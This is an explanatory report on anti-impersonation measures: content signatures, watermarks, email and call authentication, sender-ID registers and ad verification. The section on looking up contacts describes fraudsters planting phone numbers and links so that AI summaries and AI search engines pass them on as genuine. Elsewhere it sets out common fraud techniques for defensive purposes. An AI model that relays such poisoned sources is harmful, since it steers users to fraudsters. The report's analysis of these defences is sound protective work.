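A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the content is true. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the system is not built to detect signs of deepfakes or check facts, so a video that makes false claims can still have a valid record.

The signer may also have no connection with the institution in the video. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The clip's record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". If a fraudster had used Sora to make a video of a fake bank chairman, OpenAI's signature would have been just as valid. A careful viewer could have learned from the signature that the chairman was synthetic, but not whether the bank had approved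 the video.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, an extension to the standard, addresses part of this problem by letting a named person or organisation add its own signature. The signer chooses which statements to endorse, lists their hashes and signs the list with its own credential. The working group treats this signature as a trust signal independent of the one from the tool that made the record.

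In the example, the maker of the editing software might sign the overall record, while the bank signs a list that includes the video's hash and the statement naming the bank as publisher. A fraudster could name the bank in an ordinary statement but couldn't produce the bank's signature on it.

The customer still has to know which name to expect. A certificate authority might reasonably issue a certificate to a newly registered firm with a name much like a real bank's. An invented law firm could also get one if it were registered.

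All of these signatures depend on cryptography. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

### Watermarks

A Content Credentials record is stored alongside the picture or sound in a file, and many programs discard it when they save a copy. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is part of the picture or sound itself. To watermark an image, a generator changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector recognises. A speech generator can do much the same with sound.

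Signatures and watermarks can work together. A watermark can contain an identifier for a stored copy of the signed record, so software can find the record even after a program has removed it from the file.

Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust. In one method, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves before each token (a word or part of a word), and picks slightly more often from the favoured half. A detector with the same key counts the favoured tokens. If k of the n tokens in a text are favoured, the detector calculates

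z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the half that chance would give.

If the watermark raises the favoured share to 60%, a 200-token text would have about 120 favoured tokens and a z of 2.8. Only about 0.3% of unmarked texts of that length would reach that count by chance. A 40-token text message would have about 24 favoured tokens and a z of 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked messages of that length would reach that count by chance. A detector therefore can't reliably recognise the watermark in a short scam text.

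The more basic limit is that only generators whose developers cooperate add watermarks, and a fraudster can use a downloadable model that adds none. Even a cooperating developer may omit some marks from some products. In 2025, according to the Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

A detected watermark doesn't prove fraud either, because genuine institutions also use AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. That video isn't fraudulent, but the company would have to label it.

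A watermark can be a useful warning that a file is fake, but its absence may be only weak evidence that the file is genuine. For example, suppose a detector finds a watermark in 30% of fake files and 5% of genuine ones. Finding a watermark multiplies the odds that a file is genuine by 5/30, or about 0.17, and finding none multiplies them by 95/70, or about 1.4. Starting from even odds, a file with a watermark would be 14% likely to be genuine, and a file without one would be 58% likely.

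People also need a detector they can use. At the time of the Post's test, the detectors for SynthID and Sora weren't public. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### Do platforms keep and show the records?

Most people watch videos in an app, so they depend on the app to keep a video's signed record and show it to them. Platforms usually compress uploads, which changes the file so that it no longer matches the hash in the record. To keep the record valid, a platform has to add its own signed entry describing the change.

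In October 2025, the Post uploaded a single Sora clip to eight social platforms, and all eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to open.

The same month, Indicator reported a larger test using 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

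Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, from March 2026, which tested whether platforms labelled more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Some of the failures came from companies marking files in different ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that Meta's tool put its AI label in a different part of the file from the C2PA record. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA records, but Pinterest detected only OpenAI's.

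Fraudulent posts would probably get fewer labels than the test posts did. The testers used tools from three large companies that had promised to mark their output, and had no reason to hide where the files came from. Both audits took place before the legal duties to mark AI output began in August 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well companies now comply.

### When the signature is missing

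Most messages that people receive have no signature, so what matters in practice is how suspicious they should be of an unsigned one. Let s be the share of genuine messages that arrive with a valid signature, and assume that forgers never hold one. An unsigned message then has a likelihood ratio of

P(unsigned | genuine) / P(unsigned | fake) = (1 − s) / 1

Starting from even odds, the chance that an unsigned message is genuine is

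P(genuine | unsigned) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

Suppose genuine and fake messages are equally common and no fakes are signed. If 5% of genuine messages are signed, the chance that an unsigned message is genuine is 0.95/1.95, or 49%, so the missing signature is almost no evidence of fraud. If 95% are signed, the chance falls to 0.05/1.05, or 5%.

| Share of genuine messages that arrive signed | Chance an unsigned one is genuine, from even odds | The same, starting from 1 in 10 | Genuine messages lost per 1,000 if the reader rejects all unsigned ones |
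| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 49% | 9.5% | 950 |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% | 500 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 50 |

The last column counts false rejections. While signing is rare, a customer who ignored everything unsigned would miss nearly all of the bank's genuine messages. Signing therefore gives early adopters little protection against fakes, although a signature is still strong evidence that a message is genuine.

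Defenders of Content Credentials reply that institutions could sign everything they issue. The US National Security Agency's *Content Credentials* (2025) urges organisations to start now, and notes that the records suit video, audio and text as well as news photographs. The reply is stronger than the low average rate of signing suggests, because a bank's customers only need to know how often that bank signs. If one bank signed 95% of its videos and told its customers so, the bottom row would apply to videos in its name even if no other bank signed anything.

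But s includes only signatures that reach viewers, so it depends on the platform as well as the bank. If the bank signed 95% of its videos and a platform kept and showed 67% of the signatures, s would be about 64%, and an unsigned video would have a 27% chance of being genuine. If the platform showed only 14% of the signatures, that chance would be 46%. The 67% and 14% rates come from tests of AI labels on LinkedIn and Instagram, so they're only a rough guide to how platforms would treat a bank's signature.

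Customers would also have to notice that a signature was missing, which is harder than noticing a warning. Software could do this for them if it had a list of institutions that sign everything and could identify which institution a video appeared to come from. An invented firm wouldn't be on the list, so the software wouldn't flag its unsigned videos.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark. These duties have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the duties now cover both old and new systems. Providers don't have to mark content that was in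 circulation before August, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Signatories normally have to use at least two kinds of marking. IPTC (2026) describes these as signed, time-stamped metadata (information stored with the file) and an imperceptible watermark, and says that only C2PA meets the conditions for the metadata. The law firm Freshfields reports that free-form text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. Text under 200 tokens needs neither metadata nor a watermark.

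By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' part of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. The National Bank of Romania has signed the other part, which covers organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text. The bank apparently thinks it may publish such material, which is another reason not to treat an AI label as a sign of fraud.

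According to the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding on courts, a social media platform that only distributes other people's content has no duty under the AI Act to keep the marks, although the Commission strongly encourages it to. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce risks.

The marking duty applies to open-source systems, but not to someone who releases only a component, such as a model. If a fraudster builds a private tool around a downloaded model, the fraudster may be the only person required to mark its output.

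The Act also requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes visibly. The Commission counts any activity that regularly earns someone money as professional, so the requirement seems to apply to fraudsters who make a living from fake videos of bank chairmen. The definition of a deepfake includes depictions of people who don't exist but plausibly could, so it would cover a realistic portrait of an invented attorney. Fraudsters are unlikely to comply, but the requirement may give prosecutors another offence to charge.

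Even the duty to provide detection tools mostly helps people who are already suspicious. The law requires that people get the information by their "first exposure" to the content, which the Commission interprets as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the detection tool. Victims never open the tool if they believe the caller.

California's rules also took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed them from January. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), they apply to publicly accessible generative AI services with more than one million monthly users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool. The rules don't cover text, and a fraudster can decline the visible disclosure.

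Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), each provider's detection tool need only recognise that provider's own output. Someone with a suspicious video might therefore have to try several companies' tools, and even if every result were negative, the video could still have come from somewhere else. The EU's rules go further and require marking and detection methods to work across providers as far as technically feasible.

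California will soon fill one of the gaps in the AI Act. From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The National Law Review puts the threshold at two million monthly users. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must give users the option to embed a hidden disclosure in their recordings. This should make it easier to show that a recording is genuine, whereas the current duties only help to identify AI output.

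### How little of this fraud travels in files

Content Credentials work with media files such as JPEG images, MP4 videos, WAV recordings and PDFs, but most of the impersonation in the cases described so far happened through chats, calls and web pages. The table compares what a signed record could cover with what the AI Act, as the Commission interprets it, requires an AI tool to mark.

| What the target receives | Can it carry Content Credentials? | Must the AI tool mark it under EU law? |
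| --- | --- | --- |
| Text message or chat | No | New text yes, though the code exempts short texts; translations no |
| Fake login page | Mostly no, apart from image files on the page | Not the page's code |
| Phone call in a cloned voice | No, because the call sends no file | Yes, in the speech itself |
| Forged membership card, sent as an image | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded video of an executive | Yes | Yes |

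The exemption for translations makes sense for honest users, since a translation doesn't change the author's meaning. But the "False Witness" scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation. The Commission also exempts grammar corrections and minor style edits, which would include fixing a scammer's clumsy English. Rewriting that changes a text's style and meaning does require a mark, but a victim reading one short message at a time would have little chance of detecting it.

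Source code is exempt from marking because computers, not people, read it. AI-generated code for a copy of a bank's login page therefore doesn't need a mark, even though people see and trust the page.

Cloned speech needs a watermark, but the person who answers the phone usually has no detector. The watermark would also have to remain detectable after transmission over the phone line.

Signed records and watermarks would have helped most with the forged paperwork in "False Witness". OpenAI's tools attach C2PA records to images, so a victim who received the fake New York bar card might have discovered that AI had made it, but only if the messaging app had kept the record and the victim had thought to check it.

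Content Credentials would have helped much less at Fideuram, where the fraudsters used a WhatsApp message, a phone call and emails. Email has a separate signing system, but neither the message nor the call could have carried Content Credentials. Even if the lawyer's firm had signed every document and video it published, the chairman would have had no signature to check on the call.

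## Authenticating calls, texts, emails and web addresses

The methods for checking where a contact comes from differ for emails, calls, texts and websites, but mail providers, phone companies and web browsers do most of the checking automatically. They check an identifier, such as a phone number or a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign). A fraudster can often pass these checks by using their own identifier, so the recipient has to notice that it isn't the institution's.

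### Email

Suppose a bank called Harbour Bank owns the domain harbourbank.example and emails a customer from alerts@harbourbank.example. When the message arrives, the customer's mail provider can run three checks.

Under Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a bank publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the recipient's email provider checks whether the sending server is on that list. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature to the message, which the provider verifies with a public key that the bank has published.

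Neither check covers the address that the customer sees. SPF uses a return address that mail apps normally hide, and a DKIM signature names a domain of its own. A fraudster could therefore pass both with a domain they own while the "From" line shows the bank's address. The third check, DMARC, compares the domains:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line)

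The bank can also ask email providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails authentication. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, treats this request as only a preference, so the provider makes the final decision.

| Email | SPF and DKIM | DMARC | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine, from alerts@harbourbank.example | Pass for the bank's domain | Pass | Inbox |
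| Forged, showing the same address | Pass for the fraudster's domain | Fail | Rejected, if the bank asks for this and the provider agrees |
| Lookalike, from alerts@harbourbank-help.example | Pass for the lookalike domain | Pass | Inbox, unless a spam filter objects |

Email from a lookalike domain such as harbourbank-help.example passes the authentication checks because the fraudster owns the domain and can publish a server list and a key for it. Many mail apps also show only the sender's display name, which none of the checks covers, so the customer may see just "Harbour Bank". Email that a fraudster sends from a real employee's hacked account also passes, and it comes from the bank's real domain.

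*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that a revised version of DMARC joined the IETF's standards track in May 2026. One new setting lets domain owners say how email providers should treat mail from subdomains that don't exist, such as refunds.harbourbank.example. This helps against forged subdomains but not against lookalike domains that are registered separately.

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) is meant to show recipients the result of these checks by placing a verified logo beside the message. The domain's owner must first ask providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the checks. Large providers such as Gmail also require a certificate from an authority that has checked the owner's right to the logo, for example through a trademark. Getting a certificate for a bank's logo is much harder than registering a lookalike domain, so a verified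 logo is good evidence that the sender is genuine. But many genuine senders don't have one, and an ordinary profile picture with the bank's logo can look much the same at a glance.

### Phone calls

Under STIR/SHAKEN, a system used in the United States, the company that puts a call onto the network signs a statement about the displayed number, and the recipient's phone company verifies the signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, describes three levels of statement, called attestations. Level A means the company knows its customer and has verified their right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number. Level C covers calls from people the company has no relationship with, such as calls it passes on from abroad. The system works only on internet-based phone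 networks.

Even a correct A-level attestation doesn't show that the caller is honest. A fraudster can rent a number legally, get an A-level attestation for it and then claim to be calling from Harbour Bank. In an October 2025 proposal, the FCC acknowledged that people often don't know who is calling even when a call is authenticated.

Many attestations are also wrong. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B attestation. Only the A's were false, because a provider that gives a B doesn't vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and the published figure combines the two. In the clearest single case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the calls that carried a fake Biden message before the New Hampshire primary, because it accepted its customer's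 word about the numbers.

According to Numeracle, a call-identity company that the FCC cites, 48% of illegal calls carry an A attestation. If 80% of genuine calls did, an A would be about 1.7 times as common on genuine calls as on illegal ones, and would raise a 50% chance that a call is genuine to only about 63%. The 80% is an assumption, and many illegal calls don't impersonate anyone, but an A would need to be much rarer among illegal calls to reassure a customer.

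The value of an A also depends on which company gave it. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for phone companies, found that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 88.1% of calls signed by the ten biggest signers of robocalls (automated calls) had an A. The FCC proposes to specify what a company must check before giving an A, and to make it easier to expel companies that let illegal calls through.

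Branded calling would display the caller's name as well as the number. The FCC's October 2025 proposal would require phone companies to send a verified name whenever they tell a customer's phone that a call has an A-level attestation. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FCC also asks whether to require Rich Call Data, a way of sending such details with the call. If phone companies checked names as loosely as some now check numbers, a fraudster's call could display a bank's name, which would be worse than an unfamiliar number.

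Blocking is simpler for numbers that no genuine caller uses. Many banks have lines that only receive calls, often including the one printed on their cards, so any call displaying such a number is fake. Ofcom, the UK regulator, keeps a Do Not Originate list of these numbers for phone companies to block, according to its *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026).

Phone companies can also block calls from abroad that display a local number. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, counted about 700 million calls from abroad showing the country's +65 prefix in the first nine months of 2022. A year later, after the new measures, the count had fallen 97% to 18 million. Phone companies blocked 12 million of those as fakes. Callers evidently largely stopped using fake local numbers, though the count doesn't include any who switched to foreign numbers or messaging apps.

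Britain already blocks many foreign calls that display UK landline numbers. New guidance extends the effort to calls that display UK mobile numbers, and MLex's *Mobile phone providers face new UK rules for cracking down on scammers* (2026) says phone companies should withhold the number on some of these calls. In Ofcom's surveys, the share of mobile users who had received a suspicious call in the previous three months fell from 40% in 2022 to 32% in 2026. The surveys can't separate the effect of blocking from that of fraudsters moving elsewhere.

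### Text messages

A business can send texts under a name, such as "HarbourBank", instead of a number. Without controls, a fraudster with access to a bulk messaging service can choose the same name, and many phones will put the fake text in the same thread as the bank's real ones. Registers of permitted sender names are meant to stop this.

| Country | Register | Treatment of unregistered names |
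| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Compulsory since January 2023 | "Likely-SCAM" label at first, with blocking planned after July 2023 |
| Australia | In force since 1 July 2026 | "Unverified" label, but no blocking while the register grows |
| UK | Voluntary | No general label or block; compulsory checks on new names from 15 July 2027 |

Singapore has the longest record. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) announced the label. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, reported early results from the regulator showing that scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The register had opened in March 2022 but was not yet compulsory.

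That figure probably overstates the register's effect, because the comparison appears to start from an unusually bad few months. Over the same period, texts' share of all scam reports fell only from 10%, the average for 2021, to about 8%. If the share in the last quarter of 2021 had also been 10%, total scam reports would have had to fall by more than half. If total reports stayed level, texts must have made up about 22% of them in that quarter.

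A later fall in scam texts is also hard to attribute to the register. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that scams starting with a text fell 65% from 2024 to 2025, compared with 19% for those starting with a phone call and 27.6% for all scam cases. But registration had already been compulsory since 2023, and the ministry credited its anti-scam measures and enforcement in general.

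Some fraudsters have moved to channels that the register doesn't cover. The Singapore Police Force reports that scammers posing as couriers still send phishing messages through Apple's iMessage, using foreign numbers or email addresses made of random characters. In the first half of 2026, 89% of scam cases in Singapore began on an online platform.

Australia's SMS sender ID register relies on phone companies to check applicants. The communications regulator's *SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (ACMA, 2025) says they must verify that an applicant has a clear and legitimate reason for using a name, such as a matching business name or trademark. A company that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to A$250,000 per breach.

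Phones in Australia now group texts from unregistered names in one "Unverified" thread, so a fake bank text sent under an unregistered spelling of the bank's name no longer looks like the bank's own. But ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) warns that an unverified text may come from a legitimate business that hasn't registered yet. The label is a weak sign of fraud as long as there are many such businesses, and people who ignore the whole thread may miss a medical appointment. The rules also don't cover texts sent from ordinary phone numbers, according to 1Stream's *Australia mandatory information SMS Sender ID changes from 1 July 2026*. It is too early to measure the effect on fraud.

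Ofcom considered a compulsory register for the UK and decided against one for now. It accepted that a register could work particularly well against brand impersonation, but thought it would burden small firms that scammers are unlikely to imitate. The consumer group Which? replied that Australia's scheme costs less than 1% of the industry's annual revenue. The phone company BT argued that foreign registers had been complex and expensive and hadn't necessarily reduced scams straight away.

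From July 2027, British phone companies and messaging services will instead have to check who a business customer is and whether a new sender name fits that business. The messaging company Twilio objects that if each provider protects a different set of names, scammers can look for a provider that doesn't protect the name they want. This is a serious weakness, because a bank's customers use every network and a fraudster needs only one provider that lets the bank's name through. The voluntary register doesn't solve this, since it protects only brands that pay to join.

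An SMS blaster is a portable transmitter that imitates a phone mast and sends texts straight to nearby phones. Because the texts never pass through a phone company's systems, sender-name registers and network filters don't stop them, and a fraudster can use a bank's registered name.

### Web addresses

Some web addresses prove their owner's identity because the organisation that runs the ending checks who applies. In the United States, only verified government bodies can register a .gov domain. Other countries have similar endings, such as .gov.uk and .gov.sg, and banks have a restricted ending, .bank.

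A restricted ending such as .gov counts only if it comes at the end of the domain name. In ftc.gov.refunds.example, whoever owns refunds.example chose the "ftc.gov" part. Some public bodies also use ordinary addresses, which makes the ending less reliable as a check. Florida's SunPass toll program has a .com site, so a driver can't reject a toll demand just because its link doesn't end in .gov.

The padlock that many browsers show beside a web address means that the connection is encrypted and that the site has a valid certificate for that address. It does not show who runs the site. To issue the most common type of certificate, an authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, usually with an automatic test that is free and takes minutes. The owner of harbourbank-help.example can therefore get a padlock as easily as the bank can. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in its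 Chrome browser with a neutral settings icon, partly because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy.

With passkeys, software rather than the user checks the web address. A passkey is a private key stored on the user's device for one website, and the browser won't use it anywhere else. Even a perfect copy of the login page at another address receives no password or usable signature. Singapore introduced passkeys in July 2026 for Singpass, the login that residents use for government services.

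Passkeys protect only the login, but victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force.

### When people look up the contact themselves

The standard advice is to ignore the contact details in a suspicious message and look up the institution independently, but search pages and AI assistants sometimes give the wrong details. In August 2025 The Washington Post reported that Google's AI summary had given a fraudster's phone number to a man looking for the cruise line Royal Caribbean. A scammer can post a number beside a company's name on many web pages, and an AI system may then present it as the company's own. Search advertisements can mislead people in a similar way.

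A caller who reaches a fraudster this way is especially vulnerable. They made the call themselves, so they have no reason to be suspicious, and they expect whoever answers to ask for account details.

AI models can also give users the wrong web address for a company. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by asking where to log in to 50 brands, using simple questions such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. The models produced 131 different hostnames (full site names, such as login.harbourbank.example). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs*, 34% pointed to domains that the brand didn't own, with 29% unregistered or inactive and 5% belonging to unrelated organisations.

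The test counted each distinct hostname once, however often a model gave it, although the magazine describes the result as wrong answers "more than one-third of the time". If a model gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its hostnames would be wrong but only 1% of its answers. The share of users who would have received a bad address could therefore be much lower than 34%.

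A fraudster could still register one of the unregistered domains and wait for the models to send visitors there. This would work best if a model often gave the same wrong domain, but the published percentages don't show whether that happens.

The models Netcraft tested date from 2025. Many current assistants search the web before answering, which should reduce invented addresses, but the search can also return fake pages. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, gave a phishing link as its first source when Netcraft asked for the Wells Fargo login page.

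### Calling back and confirming in the app

It is safer to contact an institution using details it supplied before the suspicious message arrived, such as the phone number on a bank card. Customers of most large British banks can also dial 159, a shared number that connects them to their own bank. Either way, the customer doesn't need to judge the caller's voice or rely on search results to find the number.

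Calling back takes time, perhaps including a long wait in a queue, and the bank has to staff the line. It can also fail on some landlines, where a call stays connected until the person who made it hangs up. The fraudster can stay on the line, play a recorded dial tone and then answer as the bank. Using a different phone avoids this. Calling back is less useful when the supposed caller is a police force or law firm, because few people already have a trusted number for either.

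Customers can confirm a call faster through the bank's app. According to the Singapore Police Force, major banks in Singapore have begun sending an in-app notification at the start of each call they make to a customer. A fraudster who falsifies the number on the screen still can't make the bank's system send the notification. The bank has to connect its phone system to its app for this to work, but customers only have to check their phones for the notification.

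The notification fails if the customer has no app, has turned notifications off or doesn't know to expect one. It also can't expose a caller who claims to be from another organisation. Singapore's police describe fraudsters who pose as staff of the phone company Singtel or the insurer Prudential, then pass the victim to a supposed government official. The police plan to pilot a single recognisable number prefix for calls from real officials in late 2026. A prefix is easier to imitate than an app notification, so its value will depend on phone companies blocking anyone else who tries to display it.

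An app that asks customers to approve payments can help fraudsters. In the iMessage scams in Singapore, victims used their bank's digital token to authorise a transaction because they thought they were paying a small redelivery fee. The request came from the real bank, so checking its sender would not have revealed the scam. Approval protects customers only if the app clearly shows the payment's purpose, amount and recipient, and customers read these details.

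### Two-person approval

Companies can require a second employee to approve large payments or changes to a supplier's bank details. In principle, this greatly reduces the risk of fraud. If a fraud would fool each employee 10% of the time, and they judged it independently, it would fool both only 1% of the time.

In practice the second person often trusts the first. Suppose the second employee simply accepts the first one's word in 80% of cases and makes an independent check in the other 20%. The chance that the payment goes through is then

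0.10 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.082

or 8.2%, which is hardly better than having one person decide. Fideuram's finance department carried out the €95 million transfer on the chairman's instructions, so the fraud evidently got past more than one person. A second approver would have been more useful if they had phoned Intesa's chief executive on a number the bank already had.

A company has to verify the payment request itself, using contact details it already had. An invoice sent from a supplier's hacked mailbox passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks, and the phone number printed on it may be the fraudster's. A company should also be wary of a new phone number that arrives shortly before new bank details, since that number may be the fraudster's too.

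The cost of verifying changes to payment details is modest for most firms. A company that makes 1,000 changes a year and takes ten minutes to check each one would need about 167 hours, or roughly $6,700 at $40 an hour. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $123,000, so the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one such loss every 18 years. A very small firm may have nobody to act as the second approver, but its owner can still make the phone call.

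The need seems to be growing in Singapore, even though scams there are falling overall. According to the Singapore Police Force, losses to business email compromise nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. Cases rose from 156 to 262, and the average loss rose from about S$125,000 to S$219,000. Urgent, secret requests are the hardest to check because the fraudster has given the employee a reason not to call anyone. A company can reduce that pressure by applying the rule to its most senior people and promising not to punish anyone for delaying a payment to check it.

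## Advertiser verification on platforms

Fraudsters who advertise online have to buy the advertisements from a platform, which can check buyers before anyone sees their advertisements. This check is called advertiser verification. The fake law firms in "False Witness" advertised online, and AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) describes a surge of Facebook advertisements with AI-generated police officers promoting similar recovery services. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements* (2026) reports at least 246 phishing cases involving fraudulent social media advertisements between July and early October 2026, with losses of at least S$1.4 million, or about S$5,700 per case.

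### From account to removal

Much of what the public knows about fraudulent advertising on a large platform comes from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported on the documents in late 2025, in articles that appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Customers needed only a user account to buy most advertisements on Meta. They could open one with an email address or phone number and whatever name and birth date they typed in.

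Platforms may check an advertiser's identity. In 2020, Google began moving towards verifying all advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta verifies all advertisers only where the law requires it, but its spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that verified advertisers bring in 70% of its revenue. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a few large verified companies can provide most of the revenue while most advertisers remain unverified.

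Next, software reviews the advertisement. In November 2025 Horwitz tested this review by asking people in advertisements whether they wanted a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The advertisements began running within about 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool generated ten alternative versions, including one that promised "a steady weekly income". Horwitz had bought the advertisements through agencies whose accounts get more lenient treatment, so an ordinary new customer might not have got them approved.

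An auction and a personalisation system then determine who sees the advertisement. Because the personalisation system is designed to match advertisements to people's interests, someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see more.

In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The rate may have been different for reports about advertisements.

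Even a valid complaint may not lead to removal. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. A fraudster who does lose an account can open another under a new name. An identity check therefore helps most when the platform bans an advertiser, because it lets the platform ban the person or company and not just the account.

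### Who is paying, and for whom they may speak

Platforms can verify who is paying for an advertisement, but verifying that the advertiser is authorized to represent the brand in it takes a separate check, which they often don't make.

Graphika's *Malicious Commands* describes a verified Google advertiser that ran around 400 advertisements for a fake "ChatGPT Atlas" browser in late 2025. The advertisements led to a page that imitated ChatGPT's branding, with instructions to run a command that installed malware. The advertiser was an Estonian company registered since 2019, though public records showed no significant revenue or employees.

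Google's identity check may have worked as intended, since the company existed and was buying the advertisements. But it evidently didn't establish whether OpenAI had authorised the company to offer its software. Graphika says scammers use verified accounts because the accounts look credible, although the label only confirms the advertiser's name.

In the UK, Ofcom's draft *Fraudulent Advertising Code of Practice for Category 1 services* (2026) would require platforms to verify, before an advertisement runs, that the account holder acts for "at least one of the persons being advertised". This wording should protect an honest shop that names the brands it sells. It might also let through a shell company that puts its own name beside a bank's logo, depending on how platforms decide who is "being advertised".

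The table shows which fakes each check could stop if the platform carried it out properly.

| Advertisement | Who is paying? | May they speak for the brand? | Does a financial regulator list them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake bank, from a customer using a false name | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fake AI software, from a real shell company | Passes | Fails | Not relevant |
| Investment scheme, from an invented but registered firm | Passes | Passes, because it speaks for itself | Fails |
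| Invented but registered law firm | Passes | Passes | Usually not relevant |
| Fake offer, from a real bank's hijacked account | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### What Meta's documents show

In late 2024 Meta projected that it would earn about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. This total includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so not all of it comes from fraud. A narrower category of "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta's staff estimated that its users saw 15 billion of these ads a day.

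Those two figures imply revenue of about $1.30 per thousand advertisements shown, or $1,300 per million. If one viewing in a million leads to a loss of more than $1,300, the advertisements cost the public more than they earn Meta.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software accurately estimated an 80% chance for each of 1,000 advertisers, about 800 of them would be fraudsters, but Meta would ban none of them under this policy.

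Any threshold implies a judgement about costs. Let p be the chance that an advertiser is fraudulent, H the harm that a ban prevents if the advertiser is a fraudster, and C the cost of the ban if the advertiser is honest. A ban does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (C + H)

Banning advertisers only when they are at least 95% likely to be fraudsters makes sense only if banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. When an advertiser is 80% likely to be a fraudster, a ban is worthwhile if banning an honest business is less than four times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone. The 19-to-1 ratio seems hard to justify from the public's point of view, because an honest business loses sales and can appeal, while a fraudster may take several people's savings. It may look more reasonable to a platform that loses revenue from every ban and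 doesn't repay the victims.

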